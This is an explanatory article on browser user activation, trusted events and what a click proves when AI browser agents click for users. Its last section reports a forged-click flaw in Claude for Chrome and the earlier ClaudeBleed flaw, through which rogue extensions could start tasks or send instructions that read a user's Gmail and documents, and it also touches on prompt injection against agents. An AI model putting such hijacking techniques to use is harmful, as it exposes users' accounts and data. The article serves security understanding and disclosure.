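# Browser user activation and what a click proves when an AI agent makes it

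## Why browsers wait for a click

User activation is a web browser's record that a page has received a click, a key press or other qualifying input. Without that record, the page cannot use certain browser features, such as opening a new window, filling the screen or showing a payment sheet. Browser makers adopted this rule in the early 2000s, when the person clicking was nearly always the computer's owner, to limit pop-up ads. AI systems now operate browsers on people's behalf, and their clicks can unlock the same features. How much this matters depends on what anyone can rightly conclude from a click.

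### Pages, scripts and frames

A web page reaches the browser as a text file, which the browser turns into the paragraphs, links and buttons on the screen. Most pages also include scripts, small JavaScript programs that run inside the page. A script can rewrite the page, send data over the network and request things outside the page, such as a new window. Scripts react to events, which are notices that something has happened, such as the page finishing loading, the pointer moving or a click on a button. The page's author writes a handler, a piece of script that runs when a particular event arrives. On a shop's page, the handler for a "Pay now" button might open the payment company's page in a new window.

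Browsers keep sites apart by origin, which Braun's *Origins, Sites and other Terminologies* defines as the scheme (such as https), host name and port in a page's address. WHATWG, the group through which browser makers maintain the HTML Standard, gives an example in *Loading web pages*. If a script on a bank's site tries to examine a charity's page, the browser raises a security error.

An embedded frame is a rectangle in which one page displays another, often with no visible border. Online shops use frames to show a payment company's card form. The origin rule still applies between the two pages, so the shop's scripts cannot read the card number.

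An origin identifies where a document came from, not who wrote every part of it. If a site loads an advertiser's script directly into its page, the browser treats whatever the script adds as the site's own. Iqbal (2026), in *What It Is, Not What It Says*, examined 1,270 real pages and found that the browser's standard attribution credits 58.7% of third-party elements to the site itself. According to a figure Iqbal cites, the median site among the thousand most popular includes 66 third parties.

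A logged-in session spares people from typing a password on every page. CS 161's *Cookies and Session Management* explains that the server answers a correct username and password with a session token, which the browser stores as a cookie and sends with later requests. Until the session ends, the site treats requests that carry the token as the user's own. A click on "Pay now" may therefore spend money without further proof of who clicked.

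### What a browser agent is

A browser agent is an AI system that reads web pages and operates them for a user by clicking, typing and navigating. If the user asks it to reorder printer ink, the agent finds the shop, fills the basket and presses the buttons, often in sessions the user has already logged into. Some agents, such as Perplexity's Comet, Dia, Claude in Chrome and Gemini in Chrome, run inside the browser. Others, such as Browser Use and SeeAct, are separate programs that control an ordinary browser through automation tools.

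The language model behind the agent commonly receives the page as a screenshot or as text, and some agents use both. Given a screenshot, the model returns the coordinates at which to click. For text, the software around the model starts from either the DOM, which is the browser's tree of everything on the page, or the accessibility tree, which exists for screen readers and similar aids. The software gives each element an identifier and passes the result to the model. The model returns an action and an identifier, such as a click on element 1582, and the software carries it out.

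Iqbal objects that both forms discard distinctions the browser enforces. Once the page is converted to text, the model receives a third party's advertisement and the site's own checkout button as the same kind of input, and it cannot reliably tell who wrote what. This leaves agents open to prompt injection, in which text in a page or message leads an AI model to follow an attacker's instructions instead of the user's.

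### How popups made the click a condition

Ethan Zuckerman helped invent the popup advertisement while working at Tripod, a 1990s company that hosted people's web pages. He apologised for it in a radio interview, WUWM's *Pop-Up Ad Man 'Fesses To An Internet 'Sin'* (2014). The invention took little work because JavaScript already had a function, window.open(), that opened a new window whenever a script called it. "I wrote the code to launch the window and run an ad in it," Zuckerman wrote in an essay excerpted in Global Voices' *Pop-up Ad Inventor's “I'm Sorry” Upsets Celebs* (2014).

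Users soon wanted a way to refuse new windows. Booton, in *[RFE] ability to say no to window.open*, had read that the Opera browser offered one, and requested the same from Mozilla, the project that later produced Firefox. But refusing every new window went too far. One user in that discussion had tried a blocking program and found that it also stopped links in email from opening. Another contributor made the distinction that browsers still make, accepting windows that open because of a click but not those that open when the user arrives at a page or leaves it.

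Mozilla's early setting blocked new windows only when the user arrived at or left a page. In a Mozilla bug report from about 2002, a contributor explained that a new window was acceptable as the direct result of a user action, but not when it merely opened with the page. Advertisers got around the setting with pages that waited for the first mouse movement, or for an image to change, before opening a window.

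Mozilla's *pop-up blocking should use a whitelist of allowed times*, also opened in 2002, proposed an alternative to blocking these tricks one by one. The browser would let scripts open windows only in response to a short list of events, mostly clicks and key presses. The first reply raised a problem that no such list can solve. When submitting a form opens a window, the browser cannot tell whether the user knew it would. The reply added that even a warning on the page would not settle this, since the user may not have read it.

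The list was implemented by February 2004, through a different request. In 2003, mattsch asked in *Non Mouse Click & Max Number of Popups Exceptions* for a way to block a site's automatic windows while allowing those that came from clicks. The developer who took this on first wrote a longer list of forbidden events. Another contributor objected that sites would switch to more and more obscure events, so such a list would never be complete. The developer agreed and rewrote the patch to block popups during any event not expressly allowed.

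The developer considered stopping clicks from opening windows, but kept allowing it after looking through a handful of sites to see what would break. On a few sites, the windows had information that was available nowhere else. Others used the click to open advertising, which the developer thought was common only in a small part of the web.

Microsoft adopted much the same rule for Internet Explorer in 2004. By default, the browser blocked most windows that opened on their own and allowed those that followed a user's click, according to Microsoft's *Internet Explorer Pop-up Blocker*. A stricter setting also blocked windows opened by a click, unless the user held down the Ctrl key while clicking. Microsoft advised page authors to have the customer click a link or a graphic.

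### The purpose browser makers give

The rule now covers many features besides popups. WHATWG's *User interaction*, the chapter of the HTML Standard that defines user activation, gives its purpose as "To prevent abuse of certain APIs that could be annoying to users". (An API, here, is a function that the browser offers to scripts.) The examples are popups and vibrating phones, and the stated purpose does not mention consent. Access to some features lapses within a few seconds of the input, which WHATWG says is meant to give users a chance to notice the connection between what they did and what the page then does.

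Engineers at the browser companies describe the purpose of user activation similarly. For Safari, WebKit's *The User Activation API* describes it as protection from a flood of popup windows and other intrusive dialogs. For Chrome, Ahmed and Medley cite malicious scripts that abuse sensitive features in *Making user activation consistent across APIs*.

Some of these features can do more than annoy the user. In a 2020 post on the blog text/plain, the browser engineer Eric Lawrence lists what a single click or key press can unlock, including popups, vibration, writing to the clipboard, prompting the user for a file to upload, and letting the password manager fill in a username and password where the page's scripts can read them. Lawrence counts this check for user input among the web's weakest protections, but also among the simplest to implement. He says browsers interpret the input as "The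 user tried to do something in this web content."

Some people also treat user activation as a sign of what the user intends. MDN's *Sticky activation*, a page of reference documentation for web developers, describes the user as "meaningfully and directly" interacting with the window, and explains that mouse movements and wheel events don't count because they are not necessarily intentional. Daniel Appelquist went further in June 2024, in a discussion of design principles at the W3C, another web standards body. The wording under discussion was that powerful features should require "some indication of user intention (such as user activation)". Appelquist compared this with the "express permission" that the W3C's work on permissions called for, and wondered whether there were two levels of powerful feature.

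These readings set very different requirements for a click. A click can filter out nuisances as long as the page cannot generate the input itself, but it can indicate an intention only if someone has that intention.

### From a click to a wish

Suppose a shop's page has a "Pay now" button whose handler opens the payment company's page in a new window. The button receives a click event, and the browser allows the window to open. Concluding from that event that the user wanted to pay requires four assumptions.

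1. **The browser, not a script, produced the event.** Scripts can imitate a press. Every button has a click() method, and when a script on the shop's page calls it, the handler runs as if somebody had clicked. The browser marks the events it produces itself with isTrusted = true, which makes them trusted events. A script-made click carries isTrusted = false.
2. **A person caused it.** Somebody pressed a mouse button or touched the screen over "Pay now". The alternative is that a program drove the browser, as a browser agent does.
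3. **That person saw what they were clicking.** They had the words "Pay now" in view and knew which site the button belonged to. They were not looking at a picture of a "Play video" button that an attacker had laid over it.
4. **They wanted the result.** They meant to go to the payment page for this purchase from this shop, and had not pressed the button by mistake or under some false impression of what it would do.

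Iqbal writes that the browser's checks assume the user performs each action and sees each page, an assumption that AI agents upset. There was little need to spell this out when people did all the clicking.

The isTrusted mark depends only on step 1. Michalski (2014), in *isTrusted in the events generated by the methods*, asked why a click from the click() method counted as untrusted when events from other methods, such as the one that submits a form, did not. Ian Hickson, then the editor of the HTML Standard, replied that this was meant to keep such clicks from opening popups. He later added that preventing popups was historically the only real use of the mark.

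User activation starts from a trusted event, so it also depends on step 1. WHATWG's description of a user "actively interacting" with the page assumes step 2, that a person caused the event. Treating activation as a sign of intention also assumes step 4. Security keys that require a touch before approving a login address step 2 directly. They report "user presence", which is evidence that a person is physically there.

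Defences against clickjacking rely on step 3, that the person saw what they were clicking. Clickjacking tricks whoever clicks into pressing something other than what they think they are pressing. One defence lets a site forbid other sites from displaying it in a frame. The address bar also relies on step 3, since it shows the page's origin only to someone who looks at it.

Permission prompts and payment sheets depend on steps 2, 3 and 4. The browser draws these dialogs outside the page, where page scripts cannot press them, and assumes that whoever presses "Allow" or "Pay" is a person who has read the question and is answering it. A payment sheet also depends on the earlier click. WebKit lists the function that opens the sheet among those that require user activation and use it up. Agent products add confirmations, in which the browser or the agent asks a person to approve a particular action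 before it happens. A confirmation depends on step 3 because the person has to see what they are approving, and on step 4 because the product assumes they want what they approve.

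## User activation: the rule browsers apply

The HTML Standard tracks user activation by storing, for each window, the time of the last qualifying input that reached it. A window here is the object that represents a page to its scripts, and a page inside an embedded frame has its own. When a script requests a restricted feature, the browser compares the stored time with the current time. The check does not consider what the person pressed or what they expected to happen.

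### The input that counts

The list of qualifying events is short. Nguyen (2023) quotes it in full in *Fix html/user-activation/activation-trigger-pointerevent.html WPT*, a bug report for WebKit, the engine inside Safari. Only trusted events qualify, and only these types:

- keydown, when a key goes down, unless the key is Escape or a shortcut that the browser reserves for itself
- mousedown, when a mouse button goes down
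- pointerdown, if the pointer is a mouse
- pointerup, if the pointer is something else, such as a finger or a pen
- touchend, when a finger leaves the screen

Pointer events cover mice, pens and fingers under one set of names, so pressing a mouse button produces both a mousedown and a pointerdown.

The click event is not on the list, but a browser sends it after the mouse button is released, when the press has already activated the page. This is why the click handlers in WebKit's examples can open the device's sharing menu without listening for mousedown.

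Moving the mouse and turning its wheel do not count as user activation, according to MDN's *Transient activation*, and Ahmed and Medley add that swiping does not either. The standard counts a touch only when the finger lifts, probably because a finger that has just landed might be about to scroll. It also excludes the Escape key, which makes sense because people mostly press it to cancel or close something. A test in the browser code on Searchfox, Mozilla's code search site, presses and releases Escape in a text box and checks that the page has no activation afterwards.

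Browsers have not always followed the list. Nguyen complained that WebKit did not seem to activate pages on pointer events at all. WebKit added a fix that September, but it caused another bug. WebKit removed the fix by the end of November and did not add a revised version until September 2024.

### One timestamp, two infinities

When qualifying input arrives, the browser works out which windows the input should reach and sets the "last activation timestamp" of each one to the current time. It does this before passing the event to the page, so the page's handler runs with the activation already in place.

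The timestamp can also hold two values that are not times. The source code of Servo, a browser engine, quotes the standard's definition: the timestamp starts at plus infinity, meaning that nobody has activated the window, and becomes minus infinity once a feature has used the activation up. Call the timestamp T, the current time t, and the length of the activation window D. WHATWG then defines two states:

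- **Sticky activation:** t ≥ T
- **Transient activation:** T ≤ t < T + D

The infinities let both conditions work without special cases. T starts at plus infinity, which no clock ever reaches, so a fresh window has neither state. If T started at zero, every page would open with sticky activation and a few seconds of transient activation before the user did anything. After a feature uses up the click, T is minus infinity. Any time is later than that, so sticky activation stays true. But minus infinity plus five seconds is still minus infinity, so transient activation is false.

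Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, stores the same information differently, as a yes-or-no flag for whether the window has ever been active and an expiry time (Chromium, 2017). Consuming the activation resets the expiry time but does not change the flag.

The standard leaves D to each browser and expects it to be at most a few seconds. Mustaq Ahmed, the Chrome engineer who co-wrote the announcement of the current model, conceded that a timer was "not ideal" but saw no practical alternative. Ahmed (2019) argued that without one, a malicious page could open a popup or fill the screen minutes or hours after a click, for instance by slowing down its own handler. According to a comment in Chromium's code, its five-second period is meant to be long enough for a very slow connection to send a request and get an answer, but not so long that an unattended page still seems active.

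A third state, history-action activation, protects the Back button. Some features let a page change how Back behaves, and a page that used them repeatedly could make it hard to leave. Each window has a second timestamp, H, and has history-action activation whenever H ≠ T. Both timestamps start at plus infinity, so the state is false at first. A click changes T and makes the state true. When the page uses one of these features, the browser copies T into H, which makes the state false until the next click. An unused click doesn't expire, so a page can use one from an hour ago.

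Oddly, the standard's wording lets a page regain history-action activation by opening a popup, without another click. Suppose a page spends its history-action activation after a click at 10.0 seconds, so that H and T are both 10.0. Opening a popup then sets T to minus infinity, so H no longer equals T and the page has history-action activation again.

If someone follows a link and then goes back, the browser may restore the old page from memory, along with its timestamps. Sticky activation is then still true. Transient activation expires five seconds after the original input, and time spent away from the page counts toward those five seconds.

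### Four classes of feature

WHATWG sorts restricted features into four classes by the state they require and whether using them clears that state. The examples below come mostly from *A frame-hierarchy based model to track active user interaction*, the explainer for Chrome's redesign of the rule, and describe Chromium's behaviour.

| Class | State required | Effect of using the feature | Example |
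|---|---|---|---|
| Sticky activation-gated | Sticky | None | Vibrating a phone, playing video automatically |
| Transient activation-gated | Transient | None; more calls can follow until the time runs out | Filling the screen |
| Transient activation-consuming | Transient | Ends transient activation | Opening a window |
| History-action activation-consuming | History-action | Ends history-action activation | Certain changes to the page's Back history |

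In the second class, one click permits any number of calls for several seconds. Ahmed defended this because it lets pages chain features. For example, a page might fill the screen only after it has obtained the user's location, or only if a certain Bluetooth device is nearby. If the first step used up the click, the user would have to click again for the second. WebKit makes the same argument, that people would otherwise have to press a button repeatedly to finish one task.

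Developers can be surprised when one call consumes the activation that a later call needs. In one of WebKit's examples, a click handler calls the function that opens the sharing menu and then tries to open a window. The sharing call uses up the activation, so the window fails to open. A second handler on the same button also fails, because both handlers rely on the activation from the same click.

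### A click, a popup and a refusal

Take a browser with a five-second window and a page that nobody has touched. T is plus infinity.

A person clicks at 10.0 seconds, which sets T to 10.0 and gives the page transient activation until just before 15.0. At 12.0 a script opens a popup. The browser allows it because 12.0 is within that window, then sets T to minus infinity. At 12.1 the script tries to open another popup. The browser refuses because T no longer holds the click's time, even though the click was only 2.1 seconds ago. The page could still make the phone vibrate, which requires only sticky activation. At 13.0 the person clicks again, which sets T to 13.0 and lets the page open one more popup before 18.0.

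Each new click replaces any earlier click the page has not used. If the page had not opened the popup at 12.0, the click at 13.0 would have replaced the first one. Ahmed and Medley describe unused inputs as fusing into a single activation, timed from the last input. Ten quick clicks followed by a pause therefore permit one popup, while a page that opens a popup after each click can open ten.

### Frames

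When a user clicks on a page with embedded frames, WHATWG's algorithm activates the window that received the click, all windows that contain it regardless of origin, and any windows inside it that share its origin. A click on the surrounding page does not activate frames from other origins, because otherwise an advertisement beside a news article could open a popup whenever the reader clicked on the article.

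Suppose a shop's page has a help frame from the shop's own site and a card-form frame from a payment company. The table gives T for each window.

| Time | What happens | Shop's page | Help frame | Payment frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 s | The page opens | +∞ | +∞ | +∞ |
| 10.0 s | A person clicks inside the payment frame | 10.0 | +∞ | 10.0 |
| 12.0 s | The shop's page opens a popup | −∞ | +∞ | −∞ |
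| 12.1 s | The payment frame tries to open a popup; the browser refuses | −∞ | +∞ | −∞ |
| 13.0 s | The person clicks on the shop's page, outside both frames | 13.0 | 13.0 | −∞ |

At 12.0 the shop's page uses up the activation from a click that the person made on the payment company's form, so by 12.1 the payment frame has lost its activation without using it. After 13.0 the shop's page and its help frame can each request a feature, but whichever consumes the activation first leaves the other without it. The payment frame cannot open anything until someone clicks inside it.

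Consumption covers every window on the page because a site could otherwise use one click several times. A page could nest ten frames of its own inside one another, and a single click on the outermost page would activate all eleven windows. If each window's activation were consumed separately, the site could open eleven popups with that click. The algorithm skips windows whose timestamp is plus infinity, such as the help frame at 12.0, because changing the timestamp to minus infinity would give them sticky activation although no input had ever reached them.

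According to WebKit, a click in a third-party frame also activates other frames from the same origin elsewhere on the page, which is a slightly wider reach than the standard describes. For example, two card forms from one payment company, side by side, would share a click under WebKit's description but not under the standard's algorithm, because neither contains the other.

### How the rule took this form

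Before 2019, developers mostly spoke of "user gestures", and each browser had added restrictions one feature at a time. Chrome alone restricted about 30 features. According to the redesign's explainer, the major browsers disagreed in every nontrivial case about when to block a popup.

In Chrome, a click produced a token for the code that handled it, and the browser had to pass the token along whenever that code postponed part of its work. This often went wrong. Ahmed and Medley tried a handler that waited a tenth of a second before opening a popup, and the popup failed in some cases. When they split the wait into two consecutive timers, the popup failed in every browser they tested, even though the person clicked the same button and waited about as long.

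In January 2019, Chrome 72 replaced the tokens with two bits for each window, one sticky and one transient. The model later became part of the HTML Standard. Ahmed reported that the change closed several popular Chrome bugs, some of which had stayed open for up to seven years while developers hoped for an ideal model.

The gain in consistency came with looser control over which code can use the permission a click gives. A token tied that permission to the code the click had set off, whereas the new record ties it to the window, and any script in that window can use it while it lasts. If a shop loads an advertiser's script directly into its page, that script can use the permission from a person's click on the shop's menu.

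Chrome planned for a click to activate only the containing windows. Ahmed and Medley described also activating same-origin frames as a temporary workaround until pages could explicitly pass activation to a frame. Firefox's developers at first saw no need to copy it. They adopted it in Firefox 75, according to edgar's *Allow user activation visibility on same-origin connected subtree*. It is now part of the standard's algorithm.

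Browsers have increased the time they allow between a user's input and a popup. According to Ahmed, the major browsers allowed at most one second as late as 2017, and the Chrome 72 announcement still gave the limit as "about a second". According to the blog text/plain, Chrome's actual limit was five seconds in February 2019 and had not changed by June 2025. Safari's engine increased its limit to five seconds in April 2022. The only reason Rousso (2022) gave in *increase transient activation duration to 5s* was that it would better match other browsers.

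Until a change in 2025, a page opened by following a link started with no activation, even if it belonged to the same site. This put sites made of separate pages at a disadvantage against sites that load one page and rewrite it, because a new page could not, for example, bring up a phone's on-screen keyboard by placing the cursor in a text field. Chrome Platform Status' *Intent to Ship* (2025) proposed keeping sticky activation when a page navigates to another page of the same origin, and scheduled the change for Chrome 142. Transient activation does not carry over. A shared browser test on Searchfox clicks a link and checks that the new page has sticky activation but not transient activation.

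Sticky activation used to mean that input had reached this particular page. With the change, a page can have it before receiving any input. *Preserve sticky user activation across same-origin navigations, block carry-over through cross-origin redirects* (klee, 2026) sets out a limit for WebKit. If the browser passes through another site on the way, the new page starts without activation. This is meant to stop the other site from sending the browser to a page it has chosen and having that page open with activation. According to klee's *Import navigation-state-reset-sameorigin WPT test*, WebKit had not yet implemented the change in June 2026.

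The latest proposal would add game controllers. A page receives no event when someone presses a gamepad button. It has to read the controller's state repeatedly and look for changes, so the list of events cannot cover it. Chromium already activates a visible page when it detects a qualifying change in a button or stick, and Jesup (2026) proposed in July to write this behaviour into the Gamepad standard. The proposal runs the activation steps directly, without an input event. Jesup pointed this out to the HTML Standard's editors in case they preferred to widen the definition of a qualifying event. Chromium's code also distinguishes real interactions from "synthetic" activations, and has several categories for messages that involve browser extensions. An activated page has therefore usually, but not always, received one of the five events.

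### Whether pages should see the record

Pages can read the record through navigator.userActivation, which has one value for sticky activation and one for transient activation. In a design review by the W3C's Technical Architecture Group, Linss (2019) doubted that browsers should expose it. Linss argued that browsers used user activation internally to control other features, and that reading it would not tell a developer which of those features were available, because the set differed between browsers and would change. Linss added that browsers might also invent other signals, such as eye tracking, and would still have to support this one forever.

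Ahmed replied two days later that every browser already relied on user activation for many features, and that many standards referred to it. Linss answered the same day that standards also refer to private browsing, yet pages have no function for asking whether it is on. Linss wrote that developers need to know "can I open this popup right now?", and the answer might depend on how often the person had visited the site, or on the battery. Linss also thought a page should pass another frame the ability to open a popup rather than user activation, which is only one input to the browser's decision.

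Linss identified a real weakness, since a page that finds transient activation can still have its popup refused for another reason.

In April 2019 Ahmed reported looking at the use cases again to see whether the state could stay hidden, but the interface remained. Chrome had shipped it in January, two months before the objection, and Safari followed in March 2023 and Firefox that November, according to web-platform-dx's *User activation*. Later work on passing permission between frames matched what Linss wanted. A proposal called Capability Delegation, which Chromium shipped in 2022, lets a page give a frame one named ability instead of its whole activation.

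### Clicks spent on something else

text/plain notes that, with human users, the rule can mistakenly grant privileges nobody wanted or block actions somebody wanted.

Because any click counts, a page can easily get permission the user did not mean to give. It can display a button only to collect a click, then use that click to open an advertisement in a new tab. Byers (2026), a Chromium engineer, wrote that activation works well for restraining embedded frames and for slowing down nuisances, such as by limiting a page to one popup per tap, but has "largely failed" as a full defence against abuse by the main page. When Chromium required activation before a page could add entries to its Back history, sites added "click here to keep reading" buttons. Byers concluded that there is "very little meaning in the activation signal itself".

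Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2019), in *All Your Clicks Belong to Me*, measured how often third-party scripts divert people's clicks. They used a browser-based tool to record click-related behaviour on the 250,000 most popular sites. They found 437 such scripts on 613 sites, only about one in 400, which together received about 43 million visits a day. More than 36% of the 3,251 addresses to which the scripts sent people were related to advertising, and some exposed people to scam software. Some site owners took part for money. The figures cover more than scripts that use up a user activation, because a script can also divert a click without one, for example by changing where a link leads.

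A single key press can also do two jobs at once. text/plain's *Attacker Techniques* (2024) explains an attack that the security researcher Paulos Yibelo had described:

1. The attacker's page persuades someone to hold down Enter.
2. The key press activates the page, which opens a popup containing another site, where the person is logged in.
3. The popup's address ends with the name of a button on that site, such as "Grant access". The browser scrolls to the button and gives it keyboard focus.
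4. Enter is still down, so the next key event goes to the popup and presses the button.

The popup blocker doesn't stop this attack, because it accepts holding Enter as user input. The attacker also doesn't need to line up windows or time a click, which older attacks of this kind required. Both sites received real input from the person's key press, but the person had agreed to neither result.

### Wanted actions refused

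The timer causes the opposite mistake, in which the browser blocks something the user asked for. In WebKit's example, someone presses a button to share a picture, and the page starts to download the file. If the download outlasts the timer, the browser refuses to share the picture, even though the person is still waiting. WebKit's developers had no solution when they described the problem.

A report on WHATWG's issue tracker describes how holding down Space can get a popup blocked. Enter triggers a button when the key goes down, but Space triggers it only when the key comes back up, and releasing a key is not a qualifying event. If someone has turned off key repeat and holds Space for five seconds or more, Firefox blocks the button's popup, as the standard requires, while Chrome and Safari allow it. Few people hold a key that long, but a busy page on a slow device could cause the same delay,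 especially with a screen reader running. The report suggests extending the timer if nothing has used the activation, and warns against giving a page two activations for one key press.

Activation also disappears when one site sends the browser on to another. A person may press "Pay" on a shop's page and arrive at the payment company's page, which has no transient activation and so cannot show a payment sheet under the original rule. Cáceres (2026) objected that standards groups were each handling this separately by weakening their own requirements, and wanted to revive Capability Delegation as a common solution. Byers replied that it covers frames and popups, but not a move from one page to the next. In May 2026 the Technical Architecture Group backed Capability Delegation for frames. For moves between pages, it saw the real goal as replacing activation with "actually-meaningful signals"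 (W3C TAG, *Question*, 2026) and asked to review whatever design the groups agreed on.

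## Trusted events: what a browser knows about the source of a click

An event's isTrusted attribute records whether the browser or a script dispatched the event to the page's handlers. The attribute must be true for the event to activate the page, but it does not record whether a person was involved. Software can make a browser dispatch a trusted click in several ways, and browser agents use them.

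### What isTrusted records

A script can create an event with any type and screen position and dispatch it with dispatchEvent(), but the browser sets the event's isTrusted property to false.

Scripts can read the isTrusted attribute but cannot change it. A page also cannot save a real click and replay it later as a trusted event, because the browser resets isTrusted to false when a script passes the saved event to dispatchEvent().

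An event can be trusted without any user action. The event for a finished page load is trusted even if nobody is at the computer. Scripts can also cause trusted events indirectly. When a script calls focus() on a text box, the browser moves the keyboard focus there and dispatches a trusted event. The click() method is an exception that puzzled Michalski in 2014, because the event it produces is untrusted.

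### Why click() makes an untrusted event

WHATWG defines click() in five steps. The browser first stops if the element is a disabled form control. It also stops if an earlier click() call on the same element is still running, so that a handler that clicks its own button doesn't loop forever. Otherwise it sets a flag to show that a click is in progress, fires a click event "with the not trusted flag set", and clears the in-progress flag. Although the browser dispatches this event, the standard requires it to mark the event as coming from a script.

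The click() method fails to activate a page for two reasons. It sends only a click event, which is not one of the types that activate a page, and that event's isTrusted value is false. The isTrusted requirement matters more when a script builds a mousedown event, because mousedown is a qualifying type. Without the requirement, any page could use a script to activate itself at any time.

A script-made click can still open links, submit forms and run handlers. If a shop has a customer's card on file, the shop's own script can call click() on "Pay now" and place an order. The browser does not decide whether the order is placed, because the order passes between the shop's page and its server. Unlike a person's click, click() does not move the keyboard focus to the button.

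A script-made click can open a popup if the window already has activation. Suppose a person opens a menu on the shop's page at 10.0 seconds, and a script calls click() on "Pay now" at 12.0. The button's handler receives an event with isTrusted = false. But when the handler requests a new window, the browser checks only the window's timestamp, which the person's press set two seconds earlier, and allows the popup.

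### Six ways for software to click

The table compares the main routes. The last two columns assume an ordinary press of the left mouse button on a visible page.

| Route | Typical users | Where the click enters | isTrusted | Activates the page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Page script | The site, and third parties whose scripts it loads | The page | false | No |
| Extension script in the page | Ad blockers, form fillers | The page | false | No |
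| Debugging protocol | Developer tools, automation programs | The browser's input handling | true | Yes |
| WebDriver | Test software | The browser's input handling | true | Yes |
| Operating-system input | Remote-control and speech software, desktop agents | The operating system | true | Yes |
| Built-in agent | Gemini in Chrome | The browser's input handling | true | Yes |

An extension is a program that a person adds to the browser. Part of it, called a content script, can run alongside a page's own scripts and change what the page displays. If a content script calls click() or dispatches an event, the browser marks the event as untrusted, as it would for the page's own scripts. An extension with Chrome's "debugger" permission can also make trusted clicks by sending commands through the debugging protocol, and Chrome displays a warning bar while the extension does this.

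The debugging protocol lets another program inspect and control the browser through commands. One command in Chrome's version sends mouse input, which the browser handles much as it handles input from a real mouse. Another runs a script in the page, with an option to treat the script as if the user had started it. This option can give the page activation without any input event.

WebDriver is a W3C standard that does a similar job across different browsers. A test program sends the browser instructions such as "click this element", and the browser carries them out.

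Operating systems also let programs move the pointer and click. The browser receives this input from the operating system, just as it receives input from a physical mouse. An agent that works from screenshots of the whole desktop can click this way, and the page gets no sign that an agent made the click.

A browser that accepted input only from physical mice and keyboards would block some of its users along with AI agents. Someone who cannot use a mouse might say "click Pay now" to a speech program, which then presses the button on their behalf. WHATWG recommends that browsers let people trigger buttons and links by keyboard or voice, and requires the browser to fire a click event when they do, even though nobody has clicked.

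### Automated clicks in shared tests

The clearest evidence that automated clicks count as user activation comes from web-platform-tests (WPT), a collection of tests that browser makers share to check their browsers against the standards. WPT's *Basic test for navigator.userActivation interface* opens a page and checks that it has neither sticky nor transient activation. The test software then clicks on the page, and the test passes only if the page now has both. The page also displays "Click anywhere in the document" for anyone running the test by hand, and the same checks apply to that person's click.

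The test does not read `isTrusted`, but a browser that follows the standard and passes the test must mark the automated click as trusted.

The HTML Standard also assumes that automated clicks give a page activation. It defines an extra WebDriver command, optional for browsers, whose stated purpose is browser automation and application testing. When the command runs, the browser checks whether the current window has transient activation, consumes it if so, and reports whether there was any. The command would have little use if automated clicks didn't activate pages.

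A developer might use this command to test how a page copes when the browser blocks a popup. Earlier steps in the test, such as logging in, may have involved clicks that gave the page several seconds of transient activation. The command ends that activation immediately, so the test does not have to wait for it to expire. Sticky activation remains, so a test that needs an untouched page has to open a new one.

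Automated clicks grant activation because tests have to exercise the features that activation protects. For example, a payment company has to check that its button still opens the payment sheet after each code change. If automated clicks gave no activation, the sheet would never open and the test would always fail. Switching off the activation check during tests would let the sheet open, but the tests would then miss a common kind of bug, in which one call uses up the activation that a later call needs.

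This was an easy choice when automation mostly meant developers testing their own sites. Programs such as Browser Use now click in similar ways on other people's sites, whose owners have not agreed to any test. A browser under WebDriver's control is supposed to set navigator.webdriver to true so that pages can detect the automation. The value applies to the whole browser, so a page cannot use it to distinguish an agent's click from a person's in the same window. It also does not prevent user activation.

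### The agent built into Chrome

Chromium counts a click by Chrome's built-in agent as a user interaction, and one of its tests for the agent's click tool, UserInteractionTriggered, checks this (Chromium, 2025). The test opens a blank page and attaches an observer that the browser notifies when a user's input reaches the page. It confirms that the observer has received no notification, then has the agent click on the page. The test fails unless the observer has received a notification after the click.

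UserInteractionTriggered does not check isTrusted or navigator.userActivation, so by itself it leaves a small gap in the evidence, which other tests in the file mostly fill. When the agent clicks a button, the page logs a mousemove, a mousedown, a mouseup and a click, in the same order as when a person uses a mouse. The mousedown is a qualifying event and reaches the page through the browser's input handling, so a page that receives it should gain activation.

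The agent's tool also imitates human timing by pausing before it releases the mouse button. The tests set this delay to 200 milliseconds and check that at least that much time passes between mousedown and mouseup.

The tool also makes some checks before it clicks. If a button is out of view, the tool scrolls to it first, as a person would have to. It sends no events to a disabled button, and it rejects coordinates outside the visible part of the page. These checks make it more likely that a click lands where the agent aimed it, but they don't test whether the agent should have aimed there.

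An agent can press buttons that the page's own scripts cannot. In one Chromium test, the agent presses a button inside a bar.com frame on a foo.com page. The same-origin policy would stop a script on foo.com from calling click() on that button, but the agent's click comes from outside both pages, as a person's does. An agent could therefore press a button inside a payment company's card form on a shop's page.

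### A forged click in Claude for Chrome

Developers can also check isTrusted in their own handlers. Anthropic left this check out of its browser agent, the Claude in Chrome extension (called Claude for Chrome in July 2026 news reports). As a result, other extensions could start some of the agent's tasks with a click that no user had made.

One of Claude for Chrome's content scripts watched Anthropic's website, claude.ai, for clicks on a button that started a ready-made task. When a click arrived, the script opened the extension's side panel with the task's prompt already loaded. According to The Hacker News, a security news site, the script did not check isTrusted. If another extension could run a script on claude.ai, that script could generate a click, and Claude for Chrome would treat it as the user's request.

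Ax Sharma of the security company Manifold Security found the flaw, as reported in TechRadar's *'The bypass is still six lines of JavaScript'*. Manifold demonstrated it from the browser's developer console on claude.ai, not from a second extension. This makes little difference to the finding, because events created by a script have isTrusted = false either way, and the logs recorded Claude for Chrome acting on such an event. The Hacker News also unpacked version 1.0.80 of the extension, searched all 90 of its JavaScript files, and found the check still missing.

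A more capable model would not have helped, because the extension accepted the click before the model had any input to evaluate. The model then received a prompt that Anthropic had written. Manifold got the same result with the panel set to Opus, Sonnet or Fable, three of Anthropic's models.

The attack required the victim to have installed a second extension with access to claude.ai, either a malicious one or a harmless one that an attacker had taken over. The attacker was also limited to nine fixed tasks, a restriction Anthropic introduced in May 2026 after an earlier flaw called ClaudeBleed. The security company LayerX had found that Claude for Chrome trusted anything that came from claude.ai without checking which script had sent it, so a rogue extension could send the agent any instructions. Of the nine tasks, three were practice exercises for new users, three worked with DoorDash, Salesforce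 and Zillow, and three read the user's Gmail, latest Google Doc and calendar.

The restriction was an improvement because an attacker could no longer write the prompt, but it still didn't check who the caller was. Malwarebytes' *Claude for Chrome flaw could let rogue extensions access your Gmail* (2026) makes this criticism of the May fix, though it treats the forged click and ClaudeBleed as a single flaw.

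By default, the forged click only loaded the task, and the user had to approve it in a box before the agent read anything. For users who had turned on "Act without asking", the task ran immediately without approval. Manifold rated the flaw's severity 7.7 out of 10 in the default mode and 9.6 with "Act without asking" on. It also found that the panel could start without any permission checks if its web address contained a certain setting, but only the extension could build that address, so an attacker would have needed another flaw to exploit this.

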